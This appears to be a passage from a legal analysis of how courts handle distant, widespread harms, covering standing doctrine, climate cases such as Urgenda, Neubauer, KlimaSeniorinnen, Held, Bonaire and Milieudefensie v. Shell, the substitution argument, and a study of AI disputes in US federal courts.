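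The lawyers then challenged a single government decision. On 16 November 2026, in *Lighthiser v. EPA*, 21 children and young adults, 16 of them from the earlier case, asked a federal appeal court in Washington to overturn the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule limiting carbon emissions from power plants. *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA* (Drugmand, 2026) describes the narrow target as a response to the Ninth Circuit's objections. The court can set aside the repeal without supervising hundreds of other decisions, which avoids the worst problem with the earlier case. The petitioners still have to show that the repeal will injure them.

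A lawsuit against one company would also avoid much of this difficulty, because an order to stop a particular practice does not put a judge in charge of national policy. But redressability would still be an obstacle if competitors would soon adopt the same practice.

### Attorneys general and state courts

The easiest way around these limits is for a public official to sue. A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, can enforce the state's laws on behalf of all its residents and normally doesn't have to show a personal injury in the state's own courts. In the *Reserve Mining* litigation over fibres in Lake Superior, the federal government sued with three states on its side, so no resident of Duluth had to prove a personal risk of cancer.

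The drawback of relying on attorneys general is that citizens generally cannot force them to sue. Most are elected politicians with limited staff. The Supreme Court may also restrict their lawsuits over climate change. *Supreme Court case could crimp states' ability to sue oil and gas* (Patteson, 2026) previews an October hearing in a case that could determine whether states may bring such suits against oil and gas companies.

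Private claimants can use state courts too. Article III does not bind those courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), and each state sets its own rules on standing. If a defendant moves a case to federal court and the claimant lacks federal standing, the judge normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

Young climate claimants have done better in some state courts. In *Held v. Montana*, the court struck down a state law that stopped officials from considering climate effects when approving fossil fuel projects. Hawaii settled a similar case by agreeing to decarbonise its transport by 2045, according to Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Appeal in Climate Change Lawsuit*. It helped that both states' constitutions explicitly protect the environment. Courts in Alaska and Florida dismissed comparable cases as political questions,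 meaning ones that elected officials should decide.

### Associations and small probabilities

An association can sue for its members even if it has suffered no loss itself. Under *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), at least one member must have standing, the case must relate to the association's purpose, and the court must be able to decide it without each member taking part. Claims for injunctions usually meet the last condition because nobody has to calculate individual losses. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights let an association of older Swiss women bring a climate case but rejected the claims of four individual members.

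In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), members of environmental groups had stopped fishing and swimming in a South Carolina river because a company was discharging mercury into it. The trial judge had found no proof that the discharges harmed the river. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the members' reasonable concerns, which had changed how they used the river, were enough for standing. Precautions did not count in *Clapper* because the plaintiffs could only guess at the surveillance, whereas nobody in *Laidlaw* disputed that the mercury was going into the river.

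A large membership can make a small risk look more substantial. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an appeal court in Washington considered a rule allowing the continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Estimates of the extra lifetime risk of skin cancer ranged from one in 200,000 to one in 129,000 for each person. The association had about 490,000 members, so two to four of them would be expected to develop the disease:

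490,000 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 2.5 and 490,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.8

The court held that this was enough. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a similar use of statistics. An association with 700,000 members had argued that some of them would surely visit forests affected by the rules it was challenging. The justices ruled, five to four, that it had to identify members who would suffer harm.

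When a danger threatens everyone, an association can easily name a member at risk. But a catastrophe, unlike a pesticide, does not produce a few predictable victims. If a disaster that would kill everyone has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, an association of 490,000 people has 49 expected deaths, yet by far the most likely outcome is that none of its members die. A judge could treat the 49 expected deaths as a substantial injury, or find each member's one-in-10,000 risk too small. The methyl bromide ruling gives the first approach some support, but *Summers* makes that ruling harder to rely on.

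An association can also claim that the defendant injured it directly, by forcing it to spend time and money on a problem. Federal courts have become less receptive to this argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors' groups had spent money opposing looser rules on an abortion drug, and the Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit vacated a judgment for groups that had challenged an immigration rule, and told the trial judge to reconsider their standing in light of *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*.

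### Statutes that give people a right to sue

Legislatures can authorize private lawsuits, as Congress did when it let anyone sue over dangerous waste. In federal court, however, the claimant must still show a personal injury. The conservationists in *Lujan* relied on a statute that let "any person" sue, and they still lost. In *TransUnion*, the Court repeated that a violation of a statute is not enough unless it causes the claimant concrete harm.

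Procedural rights are a partial exception. The *Lujan* majority said that someone living beside the site of a planned dam can sue if the government licenses the dam without the environmental study the law requires, even though the study might not change the decision and the dam might not be finished for many years. A law requiring a safety study before a dangerous project could therefore help people who fear distant harm, but the court would order only the study. The claimant also needs to be something like a neighbour, since the Court said someone living at the other end of the country could not bring the same case.

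State legislatures have more freedom to decide who may sue. Michigan's Environmental Protection Act of 1970 lets any person sue to protect the state's air, water and other natural resources. A state could pass a similar law for dangerous technology, and its own courts could hear cases from people who have not been injured themselves.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Unlawful" covers violations of other laws, so a claimant can often use this statute to enforce a law that does not itself allow private lawsuits. Under the statute, courts can grant injunctions and order a company to return money but cannot award damages.

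Anyone could once sue under the statute on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements, and in 2004 voters approved Proposition 64 to stop them. A private claimant must now have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can still sue without having suffered any loss.

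It is odd to require that someone who fears a catastrophe has lost money. A customer who paid $20 for a product because of a false safety claim meets that requirement and may sue, but a neighbour who might die in an accident at the company's factory does not meet it, because they have lost nothing yet.

Organisations have an easier route. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), the health insurer Aetna tried to stop doctors from referring patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent time investigating the policy, advising doctors and preparing materials about it. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that diverting paid staff from other work could count as losing money or property. To qualify, an organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must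 threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

An established safety group that spent staff time responding to an AI company's unlawful practice might meet those conditions in California, although the same spending would probably not give it standing in federal court. A group founded in order to sue would probably not meet the conditions. Even with standing, a group would still have to prove that the practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

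### The special-injury rule in public nuisance

Public nuisance concerns rights that the public shares, so it seems to fit a danger to everyone. But a private person can usually sue only for a special injury, one that differs in kind, not just in severity, from what everyone else suffers. The rule goes back to the 1530s, when an English judge named Fitzherbert discussed a trench dug across a highway. Everyone who has to go around the trench suffers the same inconvenience, which is for public authorities to deal with, but a rider who falls into it at night can sue. California's Civil Code allows a private person to sue over a public nuisance if it is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise".

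In *Burgess v. M/V Tamano* (1973), a federal judge applied the rule to a tanker's oil spill in Casco Bay, Maine. He let commercial fishermen and clam diggers sue because they made their living from the water. He dismissed the claims of beach-town businesses that had lost tourists, because he saw their losses as part of the harm to the whole community.

The rule protects defendants from thousands of identical lawsuits and leaves public rights to public officials. It works badly for catastrophic risks. If a laboratory's virus threatened a whole country, someone living next door might face a greater risk than others, but the injury would be of the same kind. Nobody would have a special injury, and a private claim would fail because the danger was so widespread.

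The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes influential summaries of the law. Its 1979 *Restatement (Second) of Torts* would let people seek an injunction against a public nuisance without showing a special injury if they have standing to represent the public, for example in a citizen's action or a class action. The Hawaii Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Akau v. Olohana Corp.* (1982), letting residents sue over access to public beaches without showing a special injury. Most states still require one.

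### AI disputes in the federal courts

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines how AI disputes fare in the federal courts. Yu, Hutson and their colleagues searched a government database for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. They found 727 and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026. They developed categories by reading batches of cases, used GPT-5 to classify most of the rest, and checked a random sample of 50 by hand.

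| Main subject | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 | 4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% |

The largest group of cases mostly concerned AI-written court filings. The researchers had started with a category for safety and certification but found no litigation that fitted it. By contrast, failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the AI incidents in a public database. The researchers suggest that federal judges mainly see harms that existing law recognises, and that a near miss with no identifiable victim rarely reaches them.

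They also found that cases often ended on procedural grounds before a judge considered whether the AI had done harm. Defendants argued that the claimant had no concrete injury, that the court had no authority over a company based elsewhere, or that the claimant had agreed to private arbitration. Internet platforms also relied on a federal statute that shields them from liability for users' posts. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), for example, victims of terrorist attacks and their families alleged that Facebook's algorithms had spread the attackers' propaganda, and the court dismissed the claims under that statute.

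Yu and Hutson did not count how many cases ended this way, so "often" reflects their reading of the opinions. Their search also missed cases that settled without a written opinion and all state court cases. Claimants who cannot meet the federal standing rules are most likely to sue in state court.

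## A government's duty to prevent distant harm

Unlike the American judges in *Juliana*, judges in several other countries have decided whether their government's climate policy violated people's rights, and some have ordered the government to cut emissions or set stricter targets. Still, governments have won most such cases that reached a highest court. The successful claimants relied mainly on duties that governments already had under a constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges had to apply those duties to a danger that was largely in the future and that every country was helping to cause.

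### A 25% cut in the Netherlands

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation that promotes sustainability, sued the Netherlands on behalf of the country's current residents. It wanted greenhouse gas emissions at the end of 2020 to be 40% lower than in 1990, or at least 25% lower. Three courts in turn ruled that the government had a duty to cut emissions by 25%, but they did not all base that duty on the same law.

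In 2015 the Hague District Court relied on Dutch negligence law. It started from a 1965 case in which a deliveryman left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café and a customer fell in. Under that case, judges consider how likely an accident is, how serious it would be and how much trouble it would take to prevent. In 2018 the appeal court relied instead on the European Convention on Human Rights, where Article 2 protects life and Article 8 protects private life, family life and the home. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order on that basis.

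The Convention requires a government to act against a "real and immediate risk", and the Dutch government argued that climate change was too unspecific to be one. The Supreme Court took "immediate" to mean that a risk directly threatens the people concerned, whether or not it will materialise soon. It cited *Öneryıldız*, the rubbish tip explosion case, and another Turkish case about pollution that might appear only after 20 to 50 years. Waiting for the harm to appear would also have left it too late to prevent, because the full warming from today's emissions takes 30 to 40 years to arrive.

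The judges treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to act. The government and Urgenda agreed that warming of more than 1.5°C or 2°C would be dangerous, but those limits are estimates, and the danger might begin earlier if, for example, ice melts faster than expected. The Supreme Court held that under the precautionary principle this possibility called for larger cuts in emissions.

The government also argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny share of the world's total and that cutting them would not measurably affect temperature. The court replied that each country must do "its part". It compared the problem to several countries polluting one river, where each is responsible for its own discharge. If a small share were a defence, almost every country could use it, and Urgenda could not bring them all before a Dutch court. The judges added that no reduction is negligible, since every tonne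 avoided leaves more of the carbon budget. That reason depends on the physics of warming, in which each tonne emitted does a little harm of its own.

The appeal court rejected two related defences for lack of evidence. The government had argued that Dutch cuts would free up permits in the EU's emissions trading system for other countries to use, and that companies might move abroad. The court saw no reason to assume that other EU countries would do less than the Netherlands, since several were well ahead of it, and found that the government had not shown that any company would leave.

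The courts still needed a number. They reached 25% in five steps:

1. A safe limit: scientists and governments had long agreed that warming should not exceed 2°C, which meant keeping greenhouse gases below 450 parts per million in 2100.
2. A cut for rich countries: in 2007 the IPCC published a scenario for staying below that level, in which developed countries as a group emitted 25% to 40% less in 2020 than in 1990.
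3. International support: UN climate conferences from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015 repeatedly endorsed that range. Their decisions did not bind anyone, but the Supreme Court treated them as evidence of a consensus, which judges must consider when they interpret the Convention.
4. The Dutch share: the government objected that the range applied only to the group. The court saw no reason for the Netherlands to do less than the average, because its emissions per person were very high.
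5. The government's own plans: until 2011 the Netherlands had aimed for 30%, and in 2009 a minister had told parliament that developed countries needed to cut by 25% to 40% for a credible chance of staying below 2°C. The government then switched to an EU-wide target of 20% without giving a scientific reason.

The courts chose the bottom of the range and left the government free to decide how to reach it. When the appeal court ruled, officials already expected a cut of about 23%, so the order required little more than they had forecast.

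The outcome depended largely on the fifth step, because it put the burden of explanation on the government. The government said it could make up for lost time with faster cuts after 2020. It did not say how, beyond asserting that there "are certainly possibilities", and the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. In an ordinary nuisance case, the claimant would have had to prove that the delay was dangerous.

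### Germany's carbon budget and future freedom

In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated a future burden as a present one. A 2019 statute required Germany to cut emissions to 55% below the 1990 level by 2030 but contained few provisions for later years. The claimants were mostly young people, including some who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal.

They argued that the state was failing to protect their lives, health and property. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect people from climate change, but it gave parliament wide discretion over the means and did not find the statute plainly inadequate. The claimants living in Germany won on a different argument, which concerned their freedom:

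1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, also for future generations. The court held that this requires Germany to become climate neutral eventually, and parliament had adopted the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. That goal leaves Germany a limited amount of carbon dioxide to emit. An official advisory council had estimated it at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.
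3. The statute let Germany use most of this amount by 2030. Less than 1 billion tonnes would remain, which was little more than a year's emissions at the time.
4. Almost everything people do, from heating their homes to travelling to work, still causes emissions. Once the budget had nearly run out, the state would have to restrict those activities abruptly and severely.

The court concluded that the statute already affected the claimants' freedom, because nobody could reverse the emissions it allowed before 2030. The restrictions on their freedom might be ten or twenty years away, but the law that would make them necessary was in force. This resembles the view that harm is imminent once the process leading to it is under way.

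Germany produced about 2% of the world's emissions. The court held that Germany could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries, because they would be more willing to act if they could trust Germany to act too.

The judges ordered parliament to set out by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030. They left the 55% target for 2030 in place, partly because the estimate of the remaining carbon budget was uncertain. Within months, parliament went further than the order required, raising that target to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

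South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in August 2024. The country had an emissions target for 2030 and a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, but its statute contained no targets for 2031 to 2049. The court held that this gap could shift an excessive burden to the future, and gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to fill it. The court left the 2030 target in place.

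### The older women of Switzerland

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that weak Swiss climate policy exposed them to heatwaves, which are especially dangerous for women their age. The court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8.

Four members had also sued as individuals, and the court rejected their claims. An individual must face particularly intense exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for personal protection, and none of the four met that standard. The court set the threshold high to prevent anyone from suing purely in the public interest. An association need only exist lawfully, work to protect people from climate change, and genuinely represent those affected. The Swiss association could therefore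 sue even though these four members could not, whereas an American federal court would have required at least one member with standing.

Article 8 does not mention the climate. The court reasoned that a government that must protect people's homes and private lives from serious environmental harm must also have rules capable of limiting climate change. It then listed what those rules need:

- a date for reaching net zero emissions, with a carbon budget or something equivalent
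- interim targets
- evidence that the country is meeting them
- regular updates based on the best available evidence
- action in good time

Switzerland had no carbon budget and had missed its own target of cutting emissions by 20% by 2020. Its legislation also had a gap after 2024, because voters had rejected a new climate law in a 2021 referendum.

Switzerland argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The court found it enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and did not require proof that stronger Swiss measures would have prevented any particular harm.

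The British judge Tim Eicke dissented on Article 8, although he agreed that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. He thought the majority had created a new right and a new duty with no basis in the Convention. He also feared that governments would spend time defending lawsuits instead of working on the climate.

The court did not order Switzerland to cut emissions by any amount, and International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* classes the remedy as declaratory. The Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, supervises Switzerland's response. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*, reactions in Switzerland ranged from celebration to calls to leave the Convention system, and the government resisted. After the committee's second review, in September 2025, Greenpeace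 Switzerland complained in *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* that the country still lacked a credible carbon budget compatible with 1.5°C. The committee asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA.

In October 2025, the European court applied its new approach in *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, in which campaigners challenged Norway's decision to license oil and gas exploration in the Barents Sea. The judges held that a government must assess the climate effects of burning the oil and gas before it allows production. But they found no violation, because Norway could still make that assessment before any production began. The Convention may therefore require a government to assess a single project properly, but not to refuse it.

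### A constitutional right in Montana

Montana's constitution guarantees "a clean and healthful environment". In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people used that right to challenge a statute that barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Early in the case, the trial judge, Kathy Seeley, refused to consider ordering the state to write a plan for cutting emissions. After a trial in 2023, she declared the statute unconstitutional and forbade the state to apply it. The Montana Supreme Court upheld her ruling six to one in December 2024.

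The timing of the harm caused little difficulty, because some of the claimants were already suffering from smoke and heat, and the court had held in 1999 that the constitution protects the environment before damage occurs. On appeal, the state did not dispute the judge's findings about climate science.

Montana argued that its emissions made no difference to the world's climate. Chief Justice Mike McGrath replied that Montanans could enforce their environmental rights even if others kept emitting. Otherwise, he reasoned, the right would be meaningless whenever a harm was global. Justice Jim Rice dissented because he thought the claimants lacked standing, since the statute had not injured them differently from other Montanans.

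The remedy was modest. Officials may no longer use the statute to justify ignoring climate effects, but the court did not require them to reject any mine.

### The International Court of Justice on prevention

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between countries, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu.

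They held that every country has a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. This duty comes from customary international law, the rules that countries follow because they regard them as binding, so it applies even to a country that leaves the climate treaties. Whether a risk is serious enough to trigger the duty depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. Many small contributions can together create such a risk.

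The duty is one of due diligence, which means a country must do what it reasonably can but does not have to guarantee a result. The court called this standard "stringent" because the threat is so grave. A diligent government gathers scientific information, assesses risks, makes rules and enforces them, including against private companies. Richer countries have to do more. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. Under the Paris Agreement, countries must also choose climate targets that reflect their highest possible ambition.

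A country can breach this duty without anyone proving that it caused a particular flood or drought. Causation matters if an injured country demands compensation, and the court thought it would be difficult but not impossible to prove.

The advisory opinion is not legally binding and does not give individuals a right to sue. But it interprets treaties and customary law that bind countries, so national judges can rely on it when they decide what their own government is legally required to do, as a Dutch court did six months later.

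### Bonaire

Bonaire is a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that belongs to the Netherlands. Greenpeace sued the Dutch government on behalf of the island's residents and won much of its case on 28 January 2026. The Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change* summarises the ruling.

The judges said that nobody could predict how much of the island the sea would flood. But they found that the consequences would be serious even in the most favourable scenario, in which the sea would rise by 31 to 78 centimetres by 2100. They therefore did not need to decide which forecast was right. They found that the Dutch government had violated Article 8 because its targets for cutting emissions fell short of UN standards and it had no coherent plan to protect Bonaire, although it had known for three decades that the island was especially vulnerable.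 They also found unlawful discrimination, because residents of the European Netherlands had received better protection sooner.

The Netherlands had a non-binding target of cutting emissions to 55% below the 1990 level by 2030, and the court put the chance of reaching it at less than 5%. UN conferences had called for a worldwide cut of 43% from the 2019 level. The court said the two percentages were hard to compare, partly because the Dutch figure did not fully include aviation and shipping.

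Greenpeace wanted the court to order net zero emissions within the Netherlands by 2040, but the judges refused to set a figure. They ordered the government to put binding economy-wide targets into law within 18 months, show how much the country may still emit, and prepare a plan for Bonaire that it can carry out by 2030. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), by the legal scholars Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt, explains this as an attempt to start a dialogue with politicians. The court said the existing targets were inadequate and left the government to choose new ones, which Greenpeace can then challenge. De Jong and Van Asselt doubt that the ruling gives enough guidance on what would be adequate.

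The government appealed in April. In July the broadcaster NOS found that the government was not taking the measures the court had ordered (Quell, 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*). The government also asked to suspend the order until the appeal ended, but the appeal court largely refused on 24 November, so the deadline for the new targets remains 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). The judges made an exception for international aviation and shipping. Greenpeace had made no claim about those emissions, so the lower court should not have included them, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026).

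### What the claimants could rely on

The claimants in these cases could more easily bring a distant and uncertain harm before a judge because the science was largely agreed, the harmful conduct was measurable, and the government had usually accepted a target or principle that the judge could hold it to.

| Ruling | Agreed science | Measurable quantity | Earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | IPCC findings that the government accepted | Percentage cut since 1990 | A 30% target, later abandoned |
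| *Neubauer* | IPCC reports and an official council's estimate | Tonnes left to emit | The Paris temperature goal, written into statute |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | IPCC reports | Percentage cut since 1990 | A 20% target for 2020, which Switzerland missed |
| *Held* | Findings the state did not dispute on appeal | Emissions from fossil fuels in Montana | A right in the state constitution |
| Bonaire | Projections for the island | Percentage cut and remaining emissions | The Paris Agreement and decisions of UN conferences |

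The judges did not have to choose between experts because the parties agreed on the science. In *Urgenda*, both sides accepted that dangerous warming was a real threat and disagreed mainly about how fast to cut emissions. Because emissions can be measured, a court could compare the promised percentage cut with the forecast one and identify a failure without designing a policy. The state's earlier commitment also gave judges a standard they had not invented. According to the Dutch government, the Bonaire order took effect immediately, even if appealed, because the court was only holding the state to obligations it had already accepted.

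The courts were more cautious where one of these supports was weak. Uncertainty about Germany's remaining emissions budget was part of why the German court let the 55% target stand. Countries have never agreed on how to divide the remaining emissions fairly, and the Bonaire court did not set its own percentage for emissions cuts. *Held* depended least on measurement because the statute required officials to disregard climate effects, and the judge could rule that officials may not ignore pollution without knowing how much was too much.

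### Did judges turn political targets into law?

Governments often announce climate targets that they don't intend to be enforceable. The Dutch Supreme Court acknowledged in *Urgenda* that countries had kept their conference decisions non-binding "for obvious political reasons". Critics object that judges then used those decisions to create a legal duty that no parliament had approved. The range of 25% to 40% for emissions cuts was originally part of a scientific scenario for a group of countries, and the Dutch courts made its lower end a binding minimum for the Netherlands.

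The objection is stronger against the Bonaire ruling. The district court relied on a UN conference text in which countries merely "recognize" that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 43% cut in worldwide emissions by 2030. De Jong and van Asselt write that the judges seemed to give such texts the same rank as treaties. The International Court had been more careful, saying that conference decisions bind countries only in limited circumstances, though they can help interpret a treaty.

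In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court gave countries little freedom over whether to pursue adequate emissions cuts, but wide freedom over how to achieve them. The UK Human Rights Blog (2025) makes a related but overstated complaint that the court failed to recognise Switzerland's margin of appreciation, the freedom that the Convention leaves each country to choose its own policies. Critics can still reasonably say that the pace of the cuts is itself a political choice, especially in a country where voters can reject a climate law in a referendum.

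In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court said that politicians decide climate policy, but judges can review whether it stays within the law. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the European Convention on Human Rights, so refusing to hear the case would have left a binding right without a remedy. The court added that judges may set a minimum for emissions cuts only in clear-cut cases, and that they may not order parliament to pass a specific law. They can order the government to reach a goal and let it choose the means, even if those include new legislation.

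This is a good answer to the claim that judges took over climate policy, but it deals less well with the effect on future promises. A government that expects a court to enforce its targets may announce weaker ones, or none. *KlimaSeniorinnen* reduces that incentive by making the lack of adequate targets a violation in itself, but a government can still set a low target and argue that it is adequate. Judges can reject that argument most confidently when scientists have calculated what an adequate target would be.

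## One company's responsibility for a harm many cause

Governments have told courts that their country's emissions are too small to matter. Companies make the same argument and add that if they sell less, a competitor will sell more.

Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test works when there is only one polluter, but it is difficult to apply when there are many. Suppose 1,000 factories each leak a little solvent into a river and the town downstream falls ill. Closing any one factory would leave the water almost as dirty, so each owner can truthfully say the town would have fallen ill anyway, even though the factories together poisoned it.

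Judges can avoid this result by holding that each company has a duty because it contributes to the harm. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this reasoning to countries in *Urgenda*, when it held that the Netherlands must do its part. But to get an injunction, a claimant must usually also show that the company is about to breach its duty and that the order would reduce the danger. Claimants against large emitters have made more progress in establishing a duty than in obtaining an order.

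### The 45% order against Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of the campaign network Friends of the Earth, sued the oil company Shell together with other environmental groups. In May 2021 they won an order requiring Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030. The International Bar Association's *The indirect horizontal effect of human rights* traces the order to an unwritten standard of care in the Dutch Civil Code.

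The order covered all three categories that companies use to report their emissions:

- Scope 1: emissions from equipment the company owns or controls, such as a refinery.
- Scope 2: emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys.
- Scope 3: other emissions connected with its business, including those from customers burning its fuel.

Milieudefensie estimated that scopes 1 and 2 made up 5% of Shell's total emissions, so the order was mostly about fuel that drivers, airlines and households burn.

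The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The judges considered how serious the danger was, how much Shell had contributed to it and how much Shell could do about it. They called climate change "the greatest issue of our time" and expected more of Shell than of most companies, because it had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century. Shell argued that only legislators could decide who must cut emissions. The court disagreed, because neither the Dutch nor the European legislature had ruled out further duties for companies that comply with existing climate laws.

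The claim over scopes 1 and 2 failed because Shell did not seem likely to breach its duty. It had promised to halve those emissions from their 2016 level by 2030, which Milieudefensie accepted was equivalent to a 48% cut from the 2019 level. By the end of 2023 it had cut them by 31% from 2016. Milieudefensie pointed out that Shell had weakened targets before, but the judges thought this did not show that the company would probably miss this one.

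The judges could not find a percentage cut in scope 3 emissions that applied to Shell. They accepted a broad scientific consensus that the world needed to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. But that figure is an average, and some countries and industries must cut more than others. The judges gave the example of a factory that switches from another supplier's coal to Shell's gas, which raises Shell's scope 3 emissions but may lower the world's because gas pollutes less. The judges refused Milieudefensie's fallback requests for cuts of 35% or 25% for the same reason.

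This is hard to reconcile completely with *Urgenda*, where the courts applied a group average to one country, though the Dutch government's own abandoned target supported the figure there. A country's emissions total would also fall when the factory switched from coal to gas, because it includes emissions from both fuels, while Shell's total includes only those from the gas.

The appeal judges also doubted that a scope 3 order would work, according to Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I*. Oil companies resell a lot of fuel that other companies produced. Shell could comply with a limit on its sales by giving up some of that trade, and the same fuel might then reach the same customers through another dealer.

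A limit on production is different because it leaves oil in the ground. The court thought it plausible that the world would have to restrict the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand for them. It noted that new oil and gas fields are expensive to build but cheap to run, so their owners have a reason to keep them going for decades. Shell's plans for new fields might therefore conflict with its duty, but the judges did not decide whether they did because Milieudefensie had asked only for a percentage cut.

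Milieudefensie filed a second case in April 2026 to stop Shell from drilling new fields, as it explains in *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Background of the Shell litigation*, sees this as part of a wider shift from demanding overall results to demanding specific conduct. A judge could rule on whether Shell may open a field without the court first having to calculate Shell's fair share of a global emissions cut. But the claimants would still have to answer the objection that another company might produce the oil instead.

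The first case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court. At a hearing on 22 May 2026, Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the court reviews only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their factual findings adequately. It will not hear new evidence. Before the court rules, an independent legal adviser gives it an opinion. Milieudefensie expects the ruling in the first half of 2027, while Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), suggests it could come as late as September.

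### Would rivals fill the gap?

Shell's objection is a version of the substitution argument, that stopping one producer achieves little because others will replace its output. The argument's strength depends on how much of that output they replace.

Suppose the world burns 100 units of a fuel each year, and one company supplies 20 of them. A court orders the company to stop, and its rivals replace four fifths of its output, or 16 units. The world now burns 80 + 16 = 96 units, so the company's cut of 20 units has reduced world consumption by only 4.

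The replacement may also be more or less harmful than the original, so the general formula is

Reduction in total harm = s × (1 − r × k)

Here s is the company's share of the harm, r is the fraction of its output that rivals replace, and k is the harm from each replacement unit compared with the original. In the example, the reduction is 0.20 × (1 − 0.8 × 1), or 4%. Other values give very different results for the same 20% producer:

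| Output that rivals replace (r) | Harm per replacement unit (k) | Total harm after the order, if it was 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| Half | 1 | 90 |
| Four fifths | 1 | 96 |
| Four fifths | 1.25 | 100 |
| Four fifths | 1.5 | 104 |
| All | 1 | 100 |

In the fifth row, the order makes the problem worse. That could happen if a gas supplier closed and its customers went back to coal.

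Defendants often argue as if rivals would replace all the fuel they stopped selling. That may be nearly true when a dealer stops reselling someone else's fuel, but it is less likely when a large producer closes its wells. The remaining producers may need to use more expensive wells to fill the gap, which would raise the price and lead some customers to buy less.

Whether a 4% reduction is worth ordering depends partly on how the harm builds up. If each unit does about the same damage, as is roughly true of carbon dioxide, cutting 100 units to 96 reduces the harm by about 4%. But suppose the units are waste in a lake, and all the fish die once there are more than 90. Then the same cut saves no fish. If the fish die only above 98 units, it saves all of them.

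The outcome can also depend on who has to prove what rivals would do. The Dutch government lost a similar point in *Urgenda* for lack of evidence. If the claimants bear the burden of proof instead, they need evidence about the market as well as the climate.

If courts always accepted the substitution argument, it would excuse every company in the market, as would the defence of a small share. That is a good reason to hold that each company has a duty, but an order against one company would still be ineffective if rivals simply took its place. A court that holds every company responsible may therefore need a remedy that works whatever the rivals do.

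### The farmer who sued RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, found a way to sue one emitter without asking it to emit less. He feared that a glacial lake would flood his house, and in 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for about €17,000 towards flood defences for his community. That was RWE's share of the cost, based on an estimate that it had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial emissions since industrialisation began. The figures imply a total cost of about €3.6 million. (The news site TerraDaily gives RWE's share as 0.38%.)

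This approach avoided both causation problems. Lliuya did not have to prove that the lake would have been safe without RWE, since he wanted the company to pay only in proportion to its contribution. It also did not matter whether another power company would have burned the same coal, because a flood barrier protects a house no matter who caused the warming.

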